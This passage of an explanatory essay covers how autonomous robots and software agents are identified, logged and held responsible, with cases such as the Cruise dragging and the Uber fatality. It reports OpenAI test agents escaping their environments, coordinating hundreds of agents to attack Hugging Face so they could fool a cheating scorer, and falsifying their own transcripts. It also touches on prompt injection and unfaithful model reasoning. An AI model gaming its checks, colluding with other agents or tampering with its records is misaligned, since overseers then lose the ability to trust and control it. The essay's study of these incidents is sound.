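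A drone that films a street and flies on is a much weaker case, because it does not interact with the people it films. The Medicare agent dealt with a server and not a person, so Article 50(1) would probably not have applied even if the portal had been in Europe. The Act also exempts testing before a product goes on the market, but OpenAI might not have been able to rely on that exemption, because it does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

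It is harder to say whether a delivery robot is meant to interact with people. When the worker in England kept moving a trolley and the robot kept adjusting its course, each was responding to the other's actions, and the Commission's definition of interaction includes physical actions. A provider could answer that the robot's purpose is to deliver food and that steering around people is only collision avoidance. This argument may make little difference, because the exception for obvious cases would usually apply anyway. Few people need to be told that a delivery robot is a machine. They want to know who runs it, but the Commission's examples of agents that must name somebody all involve office work or shopping.

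None of the arrangements described so far provides all three disclosures in full.

| Arrangement | That it is a machine | Whose it is | What it is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquoise marker lights | Yes | No | No |
| US Remote ID | Yes | The FAA can look up the owner; the public cannot | Position and movement, but not the task |
| Signed web request | Yes | The developer, but not the user | No |
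| Delegation token | Yes, if it names the agent | The user's account | What it may do, but not what it intends |
| Article 50(1) | Yes, unless obvious | No | No |
| Commission's guidelines on AI agents | Yes | The person it acts for | No |

### Objections to identification

Some people have good reasons not to want their machines to identify them. A man who sends an agent to book a restaurant table will hardly mind giving his name, but he might if the agent is comparing debt advisers. If the agent carried the same identifier everywhere, websites could pool their records and reconstruct much of his life. Drone hobbyists made a similar complaint about Remote ID, which shows a pilot's location to anyone with the right app. A drone retailer argued that this was unconstitutional surveillance, but a federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2022.

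One answer is for an agent to use a different number on each website, while its developer keeps a record linking those numbers to the user and releases it only to a court or the police. A shop would know that somebody was answerable without knowing who. Remote ID treats the owner's name in much the same way. As New Jersey showed, the disadvantage is that bystanders depend on officials to look up the number and tell them something useful. That seems acceptable for ordinary errands. Someone defamed by an agent would have to go through a legal process to get the user's name, as they might with an anonymous human.

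A thief could also use a stolen identifier to make their own agent look legitimate. Signatures are much safer than user-agent strings because the private key is never sent with the request. Someone could still steal a key or a token, but a shop can limit the damage by making tokens expire quickly and cancelling any it suspects have been stolen.

A genuine agent that someone else has influenced is harder to deal with. Staufer and colleagues found documented cases of prompt injection, in which text on a web page can work as a command to the agent, for two of the five browser agents. Such an agent could send a request that its user never wanted, with a valid signature and token. The identifier would then provide a starting point for an inquiry, but it wouldn't establish who was to blame. Identifiers would still be worth having, just as number plates are useful even though cars can be stolen.

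Identification can also make it easier to turn an agent away. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, complain that online platforms often fail to distinguish malicious bots from agents that a user has properly authorised, and that they block or slow down both, often in secret. X's head of product threatened to ban people who experimented with automated access. Amazon has sued Perplexity, which develops the browser agent Comet, and a preliminary ruling points towards requiring agents to have the platform's permission as well as the user's. An agent that identifies itself may therefore lose access to a service that its user could have used in person, which gives developers a reason to make their agents look human.

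Perplexity argues that its assistant works just like a human one, and human assistants do not usually say whom they work for when they enter a shop. The comparison is fair for a single errand, but a human assistant can be in only one shop at a time, and the staff can see who is there.

Pattison and colleagues would still have agents identify themselves, by declaring their purpose and who authorised them, but would give platforms duties too. Platforms would publish their policies on agents, and could restrict an agent only to prevent a concrete harm, by the mildest means that would work. Bandara and colleagues would similarly rather limit how many requests an agent can make than block it outright.

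Website owners have good reason to complain about automated traffic. Bandara and colleagues cite Cloudflare's figures from mid-2025, when the crawler run by the AI company Anthropic fetched 73,000 pages for every human visitor it sent back. Pattison and colleagues want the law to stop treating programs that collect pages in bulk the same as an agent checking on one woman's parcel. But a website can treat them differently only if it can tell them apart, and agents that present themselves as ordinary browsers make that harder.

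## What can a machine's records show after something goes wrong?

OpenAI searched the records of old test runs and discovered that one of its agents had entered Australia's Medicare portal weeks earlier. A log is a time-stamped record of what a machine sensed, decided and did, and it can answer questions that observation alone cannot. For example, a bystander may be unable to tell whether a robot detected a pedestrian but braked too late or never detected her.

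### Reconstructing a collision

A useful log contains the sensor input, the machine's internal state (including how its software classified that input), the action it chose, its software version and any commands from people. It should also include what the motors and brakes did, because a robot may keep rolling after its software sends a stop command.

Suppose a delivery robot hits a man who is standing still on the pavement and bruises his shin. He says it made no attempt to stop. The operator says it braked as soon as it detected him. The log ends with these entries:

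| Time | Distance to the man | Software's classification | Chosen action | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10.0 | 3.0 m | Shadow | Continue | 1.5 m/s |
| 14:02:10.8 | 1.8 m | Person | Stop | 1.5 m/s |
| 14:02:11.2 | 1.2 m | Person | Stop | 1.4 m/s |
| 14:02:12.0 | 0.3 m | Person | Stop | 0.9 m/s |
| 14:02:12.4 | Contact | Person | Stop | 0.6 m/s |

The log also shows that the robot received a software update that morning and that no employee sent it a command during the trip.

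The man was wrong about the braking, though a robot still moving at 0.6 metres per second would not have looked as if it was slowing much. The operator's account omits the 0.8 seconds in which the software treated the man as a shadow and the robot travelled 1.2 metres towards him.

The brakes were also weak. If they are specified to slow the robot by 1.5 metres per second every second, it should have stopped within 0.75 metres of the order, and it had 1.8 metres in which to stop.

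An investigator can find out which fault caused the collision by working out what would have happened without each one. With proper brakes, the robot would have stopped about a metre short of the man despite the late classification. It would also have stopped about a metre short with the weak brakes if it had classified him correctly at 3 metres, because those brakes needed roughly 2 metres. So the collision required both faults. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) recommends this kind of counterfactual test for accidents involving robots that work around people.

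Knowing the software version lets engineers run the saved camera images through that version and see whether it makes the same mistake. They can also check whether the morning's update changed the braking. But they can't tell from the log why the software classified a man as a shadow, and if a neural network made the classification, they may never find out.

### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They called it an "ethical black box" because they considered it unethical to deploy a robot without one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) applies the idea to robots with a separate program for ethical reasoning, and argues that a record of the program's internal states would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. This is plausible for a program that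 follows explicit rules, but less so for a neural network, whose internal state is a very long list of numbers.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft technical standard. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. When the storage is full, each new entry replaces the oldest. One entry lists the manufacturer and contact details for a responsible person. The others can hold motor commands, the motors' actual positions, camera images, sound, text commands, and a code for each decision with the reason for it.

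The draft makes nearly all the operational data in this list optional, including the decisions. This allows for robots with different sensors, but a recorder that stored little more than the time could comply. Each entry ends with a checksum, a number calculated from the contents that reveals accidental damage. The type specified offers little protection against deliberate changes, because anyone who altered an entry could calculate a new checksum to match.

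Winfield's team has tested the recorder in staged accidents, with volunteers playing the victim and the witnesses. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one from February 2024. The machine was a powered frame that helps a worker lift, so it was not acting on its own among bystanders, but the investigators faced the usual problem of conflicting accounts.

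In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul scuffles with a colleague, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes on lifting boxes alone, and one hits him in the face. He says the exoskeleton suddenly stopped responding. His manager thinks he was too upset to control it.

Two investigators who knew only the type of robot involved interviewed everyone and then read the log, which held 12 readings for every second. At the time of Paul's accident, all 12 readings had dropped to zero. The investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power; the organisers had planned the power cut. Without the log, the manager's explanation might have left Paul with all the blame.

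The scuffle was harder to resolve. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul had not used the exoskeleton to push his colleague. But a real fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log, so the investigators had little confidence in this conclusion.

The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss. It later recommends that the recorder regularly log a "heartbeat", an entry confirming that the robot is on and working, because a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder has failed. The second judgement is sounder, since the zeros were convincing partly because they matched what Paul said.

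The investigators found some of the data hard to interpret. They wished they had read the log before the interviews so they could have asked better questions, but they also warned that a log can be both persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. The trial is a good demonstration of how a log can help, but it doesn't measure how much, because no second team worked without the log. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, was also a co-author of the 2020 framework.

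A log also omits whatever the machine failed to detect. In a fictional case from Winfield and colleagues, a woman called Rose falls at home and her care robot does not raise the alarm. The robot's log has no record of the fall, but it shows repeated losses of connection to the sensors around the flat, which help explain why the robot missed it. The investigators learn about the fall from Rose and her neighbour. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* describes online interviews in which volunteers acted as witnesses to a similar scene, to study how people remember such accidents.

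### What the law requires

Recorders differ enormously in how much data they keep, and the legal duties that apply to them differ just as much. Winfield and colleagues say that an aircraft's flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's event recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds.

| Duty | Contents | How long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event recorders in cars, EU | Speed, braking and the state of safety systems around a crash | Seconds before, during and after the crash | National authorities, for accident research; the data must not identify the owner |
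| Event recorders in cars, US | Similar crash data | Seconds around the crash | The car's owner or lessee; others generally need consent or a court order |
| UN storage system for automated driving (Regulation 157) | When the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre | 2,500 entries, meant to cover about six months of use | National law decides |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events that help people identify risks and monitor a high-risk system | At least six months | The provider and deployer; authorities on a reasoned request |
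| California's immobilization reports, 2026 | How long a car was stuck, the speed limit, attempts to move it, and whether it blocked emergency crews or rail tracks | No period in the California State Assembly briefing | The Department of Motor Vehicles; the briefing mentions no public access |

The UN recording system covers automated lane-keeping in cars that still have a driver. Its records mainly show whether the person or the software was driving at a given moment. The system does not require camera images, so the records could not show why the software failed to brake.

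The AI Act's logging articles will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk. Nannini and colleagues put an agent that ranks job applicants in that class, but not an ordinary coding agent. The articles would therefore probably not require logging for the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer. A European standard on logging is in preparation, but in April 2026 Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

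California's reports count a car as immobilized only if it has stopped in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. During the December 2025 power cut, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, but according to the California State Assembly they eventually completed their trips. Many of those stops might therefore never appear in the new reports, even if they held up other drivers.

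### The Cruise collision

California law requires a driverless car to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and requires that data to be kept for three years. When a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, injured a pedestrian in San Francisco, the important question was how much of the recording regulators had seen.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing the road, knocking her into the path of the Cruise car, and drove away. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then started moving again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

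Engineers hired by Cruise later used the car's data to work out why it had moved. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull over after one. Clearing the lane is reasonable after a minor scrape, but here it made the woman's injuries worse.

Cruise met officials the next day and used video from the car to explain what had happened. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw the first impact and the stop but not the dragging. According to the California State Assembly briefing, Cruise allegedly paused the video before that part. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording.

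Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly or completely. Cruise employees who knew about the dragging did not mention it and relied on the video to show it. Cruise lost its permit, and in November 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging.

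The car recorded the dragging, and its data helped engineers explain the second movement. But the regulators knew less than Cruise because they depended on its employees to play the right footage and point out what mattered. A recording held by an operator helps outsiders only if the operator discloses all of it or they can obtain the original themselves.

California has since given its regulator better access to records, but the regulator still depends on manufacturers to report violations. When the police issue a notice that a driverless car has broken a traffic rule, the manufacturer must pass it on to the regulator within 72 hours, or 24 if the police mark it as urgent. The regulator may then request video and data on the car's speed, braking and steering. The California State Assembly points out that the police do not have to send the regulator a copy, and that it is unclear how they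 could check with the regulator that the manufacturer had passed a notice on. A manufacturer that withheld a notice might therefore never be asked for the video.

### Who attacked Hugging Face, and why

A robotaxi has its operator's name painted on the door. But in July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to investigate an attack by software agents without knowing who operated them.

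Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Staff used more than 17,000 logged events to work out the attack's timeline, identify which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. They still did not know which AI model was behind the attack.

Hugging Face tried to analyze the log with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack material. The company instead used an openly available model on its own computers.

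OpenAI had the missing information. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI says in its technical report that it detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. On 20 July it concluded that agents in one of its internal cybersecurity tests were probably responsible and informed Hugging Face. It told the public a day later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

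OpenAI (2026) first said, on 21 July, that the agents had broken in to obtain solutions to the test so they could cheat. In WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), a security researcher compared this to a student going to the teacher's house to steal the answer key.

In August, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, concluded instead that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than to steal answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 had found a way to communicate, and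 about 700 joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method. They had already found a way to produce answers that would pass, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got by cheating. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hundreds of them attacked another company for clues about this check. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating in this way.

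Hugging Face could not have worked this out from its own log, which recorded the agents' actions on its systems but not their instructions or reasoning. OpenAI's first account was incomplete but had some basis. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter summary of the same inquiry, that some agents joined in to find solutions to particular tasks.

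The investigators had much better access than outsiders usually get, but OpenAI still set the limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their review did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the company could remove any non-public information from their report. They accepted no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stated that, except where the report says otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

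Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in the WVPE report to the idea of an AI that "goes rogue", because people at OpenAI had decided to switch off certain safeguards. The agents' reasoning is still relevant, but their transcripts cannot show why OpenAI ran the test with those safeguards off and did not stop it sooner. To find that out, an investigator would need records of what OpenAI's employees knew and decided.

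### When the recorded reason is wrong

A complete log can still omit the true cause of an action. For example, a delivery robot might stop because its software mistook a smear on the camera lens for an obstacle, and record "obstacle ahead" as the reason. The entry would accurately report the software's classification, but an engineer would have to inspect the camera to find the cause.

An AI model's written reasoning looks more informative, because it reads like a person thinking aloud. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested how reliable this reasoning is. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's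 Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of these cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote quite openly about cheating, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But even a candid explanation may leave out a cause that lies in the model's training, just as people rarely mention their upbringing when they explain why they held a door open. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from other agents so readily.

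The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months and would need far more company records than the transcripts of one incident.

The agents had also interfered with the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that in more than 7% of those in the dataset, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. They found no sign that an agent had succeeded in changing its transcript afterwards, but could not rule it out. A recorder that accepts whatever a machine sends it, as the ethical black box does, would store false entries too. Investigators therefore need a second record that the machine cannot alter, such as Hugging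 Face's log of what reached its servers.

The investigators also had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators saw no evidence that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Their account of the motive is still the best available, because it draws on the attacking agents' reasoning and messages as well as their actions. It is safest to treat it as a description of what those agents wrote about their aims.

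### How much should a machine record?

Investigators would usually like a machine to record more and keep its records longer, but bystanders have reason to want the opposite, because the camera images and sound that would help explain a collision also capture people who had nothing to do with it. A robot that kept everything would build a detailed record of who uses a street and when. Several people who met the robotic bins in New York were worried about who could see the footage.

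Overwriting old data is a reasonable compromise between keeping evidence and protecting privacy. A delivery robot could keep a short stretch of recent video, continuously overwrite it, and save it permanently only after a collision. Motor commands, speeds and software versions reveal much less about passers-by, so an operator could keep them for months.

A machine has to detect an accident before it can save the recording. Rose's robot did not detect her fall, and the Cruise car misclassified its collision. A robot that brushed against a blind man's cane and carried on might overwrite the evidence by evening. Operators should therefore also have to save the recording when a bystander complains, and the video has to last long enough for someone to get home and make a complaint. A few days would cover most cases. Keeping footage of everyone's faces for six months in case one person complains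 late would be hard to justify.

Logs of software agents need to be kept longer, because people may take weeks to notice what the agents have done. OpenAI discovered June's Medicare break-in only after the July attack on Hugging Face, so a log kept for only a month would probably have been useless. But a full record of a break-in may include the private data that the agent took, so it needs strict limits on who can read it. Hugging Face analysed its log on its own computers, so no stolen credentials left the company.

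Restricting access to a robot's video doesn't protect bystanders if it also shuts out the person who was hurt. The man with the bruised shin has a much better claim to see 10 seconds of video than an advertiser or a curious employee, and other people's faces can be blurred before he gets it. To get it, he has to know whose robot it was and ask before the robot overwrites the footage.

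## Who is responsible for harm when nobody present controls the machine?

A man whose shin was bruised by a delivery robot can learn from its log that its software misclassified him as a shadow and that its brakes were weak, but not who should apologise or pay. If a cyclist had hit him, he would have known whom to be angry with. But no employee was steering the robot, the engineers did not program it to hit anyone, and the customer had only ordered lunch.

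A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame or liability. Philosophers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether autonomous machines create such gaps. Courts and legislators have to decide who pays injured people's medical bills without waiting for philosophers to agree.

### The argument for a gap

The debate goes back to 2004, when Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

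1. People can justly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person had control over it. The person must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between suitable alternatives.
2. An ordinary machine leaves somebody in control. Its manual describes what it will do, so an operator who follows the manual answers for its normal behaviour. The manufacturer answers if the machine does something else.
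3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules after it has left the factory. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Supervision cannot always restore control. The machine may act too fast, it may have information that its supervisor lacks, or supervision may cost too much.
5. Some machines will therefore cause harm that nobody controlled well enough to be justly responsible for it.

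Matthias illustrates the traditional view with a candle. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. He then imagines a robotic pet that tries different gaits, learns that galloping uses less battery power, and runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. Society could refuse to use such machines, but he thinks this is unrealistic.

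His argument depends on the machine continuing to learn while it is in use. If a delivery robot's software changes only when the company installs an update, the company can test each version before releasing it. This weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because a neural network that has stopped learning may still react to an unfamiliar scene in a way nobody predicted.

The demand for prediction is also too strict. Matthias argues that a lift manufacturer can't rely on statistics, such as a finding that 97% of its lifts run close to their best performance, because a statistic doesn't guarantee that a particular error won't happen. But people blame a driver who looks at her phone for taking a risk, even though she doesn't know whom she will hit, or whether she will hit anyone. A company that knows its robots sometimes mistake people for shadows is in a similar position.

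Some harms are nobody's fault, and people usually accept this. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody blames her, and society bears the cost. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading moral theories can attribute to people and how much people strongly feel someone should bear. Few people feel that someone must answer for the lost vehicle, but many would feel that way about the injured child.

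### Robot weapons and four kinds of gap

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime. He rejected the designers because they built the weapon to make its own choices, the commanding officer because the officer could not predict those choices, and the machine because nobody can meaningfully punish it. He believed someone must be responsible for killing in war, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

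Sparrow's conclusion does not easily apply to delivery robots. It depends on a demanding principle about war, and people accept many ordinary risks without insisting that someone be to blame for every accident. The man with the bruised shin might be satisfied with compensation, an explanation and better brakes on the robot.

The word "responsibility" can hide differences between the things people want when they ask for it. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken.

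| Gap | What is missing | Example with a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | The robot breaks a woman's wrist although everyone involved took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to others | The operator's staff cannot tell her why the robot failed to stop |
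| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A city relied on a contractor's secret safety score and cannot justify letting the robot onto her street |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineers assume that someone else is checking how the robot treats wheelchair users |

Matthias was mainly concerned with culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that this gap existed before learning machines, because large bureaucracies and companies have long spread decisions among so many people that no single person deserves the blame. An automated car can involve a driver, a manufacturer, several software suppliers, data from other drivers, and the agencies that set standards and license people to drive. AI makes blame even harder to assign because the result is harder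 to predict and explain.

They also explain that gaps in culpability matter because people who can expect to avoid blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to be compensated. Victims may also have no proper target for their anger, which can encourage people to look for a scapegoat.

The active responsibility gap is probably the most useful addition, because it exists before anyone gets hurt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who believes that her products benefit the public and that reducing their harmful effects is not her job. Punishing her after an accident might be unfair if nobody had told her otherwise, but her company could have made reducing those effects her job from the start.

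### Ways to answer the argument

One answer is that the people who decided to deploy the machine are responsible, even if they could not control its particular behaviour. On this view, releasing something unpredictable among strangers is a choice, and the people who make that choice usually have plenty of control over it. This is persuasive when they had warnings, as OpenAI did before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but less so when a company tested its robot thoroughly, had good reason to think it safe, and was unlucky.

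For those cases, some philosophers separate responsibility from fault. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) mentions Goetze's proposal that people can be vicariously responsible for a machine because they are morally entangled with it. Similarly, a parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window may have done nothing wrong, but she would be a poor neighbour if she only pointed out that she hadn't thrown the ball. On this view, responsibility does not always require control, though blame may.

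Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance. A delivery company's chief executive, for example, could publicly agree to answer for whatever its robots do. This also separates responsibility from control, but with that person's consent. An injured pedestrian would have a definite person to confront, and the executive might ask harder questions before a launch. But a company could pay somebody to take the blame while others made the decisions.

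Legislators can also assign liability whether or not anyone deserves blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but this approach separates them. The law already makes people pay for some harms without proof of fault, so a court can order compensation for a broken wrist without deciding who is morally responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting too much from liability. Compensation doesn't explain what happened, and it doesn't by itself make engineers see preventing harm as part of their work.

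Other philosophers accept that gaps exist but deny that they are necessarily a problem. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society tolerates such collapses if the overall risk and the risk to each person are as low as technology allows. Simpson and Müller can therefore accept everything in the argument for a gap except the suggestion that these harms wrong somebody.

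Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable but think the comparison comes close to assuming what it should prove. Engineers have a fairly settled idea of reasonable care for a bridge, but people still argue about what it would be for a robot whose behaviour depends on several companies and on the street around it. This is a good objection, but it should weaken as regulators gain experience with the machines.

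A last group denies that there is a gap in responsibility. They argue that the problem is too many responsible people. On this view, the executive who approved the launch, the engineer who tested the brakes and the official who allowed the trial each controlled something, so someone had enough control. This is persuasive about blame, but it may be little comfort to a victim if twenty people each accept a twentieth of the blame and none will meet her.

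In other cases, someone is plainly responsible but nobody can find them. A person had presumably started the agent that wrote the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, so his problem was identifying that person. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". A distinction like this is useful because the remedies differ. An agent identifier could help the maintainer, but it would not help the parents of a child hurt by a machine whose owner was standing in the room.

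### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is an attempt to prevent gaps through design. The phrase comes from debates over autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave it a philosophical definition that also covers machines such as self-driving cars. It doesn't require a person to hold a joystick or approve every action. A machine has to meet two conditions:

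- Tracking: the machine can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace what the machine did back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be able to understand what the machine can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it.

In the case of the bruised shin, the robot had a man standing in front of it, and the relevant reason was that it should not hit people. It detected him too late and then braked too weakly, so its behaviour failed to track that reason on this occasion.

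One failure doesn't show whether the robot met the condition, because tracking is an ability and even a careful person sometimes misses something. An investigator would want to know how the robot behaves across many trips. If it regularly mistook people in dark coats for shadows at dusk, nobody could reasonably claim it was able to respond to the fact that mattered.

Whether the robot passes on tracing depends on what people at the company knew. Suppose an engineer approved that morning's update, knew that the company had tested it only in bright sunlight, and understood that she would have to answer for the result. An investigator could then trace the collision to her, and perhaps also to a manager who had refused her more time, so the robot would pass on tracing despite failing on tracking.

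Suppose one company trained the vision software, another maintained the brakes, and a manager at a third approved the launch without knowing the limits of either. A complete log might name everyone involved, but tracing would still fail because nobody understood how a late classification and weak brakes could combine. The third company could fix this before the next accident by giving somebody the time, information and authority to understand the whole robot, so tracing is more practical than it first sounds.

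A harder problem is whose reasons count. The definition refers to the people who design and deploy the machine, so a bystander's interests matter only if those people take them seriously. A robot that doesn't move aside on a narrow pavement may respond very well to its operator's wish for punctual deliveries while responding very badly to a woman in a wheelchair. The word "moral" in the definition presumably rules out commercial convenience as an excuse, but someone still has to decide how long she should wait.

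*The Start Button Problem* (2025) adds that philosophers have not reached much consensus on either this approach or the main alternative, which focuses on explanation. It also warns that keeping machines under control could reduce the benefits of automating the work. This applies mainly to stricter forms of control, such as making a person approve every move.

### Blame on the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame often lands on the human closest to an automated system, even when that person had little control over it. She called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

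Elish drew on past accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel went out because the system had sent a command to close the valve. The operators thought it was closed, and much of the blame fell on them. In 2009 an Air France flight crashed into the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly from the software that normally flew the aircraft, and their speed readings were unreliable.

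These cases show how blame can fall on the nearest person, but not how often it does, because Elish chose them to illustrate the pattern. The people involved were not entirely innocent, but she argues that their share of the blame was larger than their share of the control.

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had been looking at her phone. The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

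Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She could have braked, and watching was her whole job, so some blame was fair. But Uber had chosen the software, the tests and a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours while a car mostly drove itself. It is hard to believe that she alone was criminally responsible.

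Delivery robots have no safety driver aboard, so the nearest human may be a passer-by or an employee watching several robots from another city. If a woman lifts a stuck robot out of the verge and it rolls straight into a cyclist, witnesses will remember that she moved it, although she could not have known what it was about to do.

### What experiments show about blame

Historical cases don't show whether people judge humans more harshly than machines or whether the humans in those cases deserved more blame. Edmond Awad and colleagues tested this in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020) by asking people to read invented cases in which a car killed a pedestrian and judge how much each driver was to blame.

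Each car with shared control had a primary driver, who steered, and a secondary driver, who watched and could take over. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some cases the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver wrongly took over, so only the secondary driver made a mistake. In others the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to take over, so both drivers made a mistake.

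When only one driver made a mistake, people put more blame on that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less, whether the human was steering or only supervising. The researchers worried that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggested that national safety rules could be a better way to set standards.

A later experiment makes simple misunderstanding a less likely explanation for the pattern. In *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues studied partly automated cars that crashed after the automation failed. Participants recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver.

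People are not generally lenient towards machines. In *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado compared how much people blamed an automated car and a human driver for a mistake in the same situation. People blamed both less when the situation was difficult, but they blamed the car more throughout.

The results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Franklin and colleagues put the human and the machine in separate cars, so no human shared the machine's mistake. In the shared cars, people may have expected the human to catch the machine's errors, and so judged the human's failure to do so more harshly than the machine's error. A robot with nobody aboard is more like the separate cars, which suggests that witnesses would readily blame it or its company. If news reports mentioned an employee watching it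 from a distance, people might shift some of that blame to the employee.

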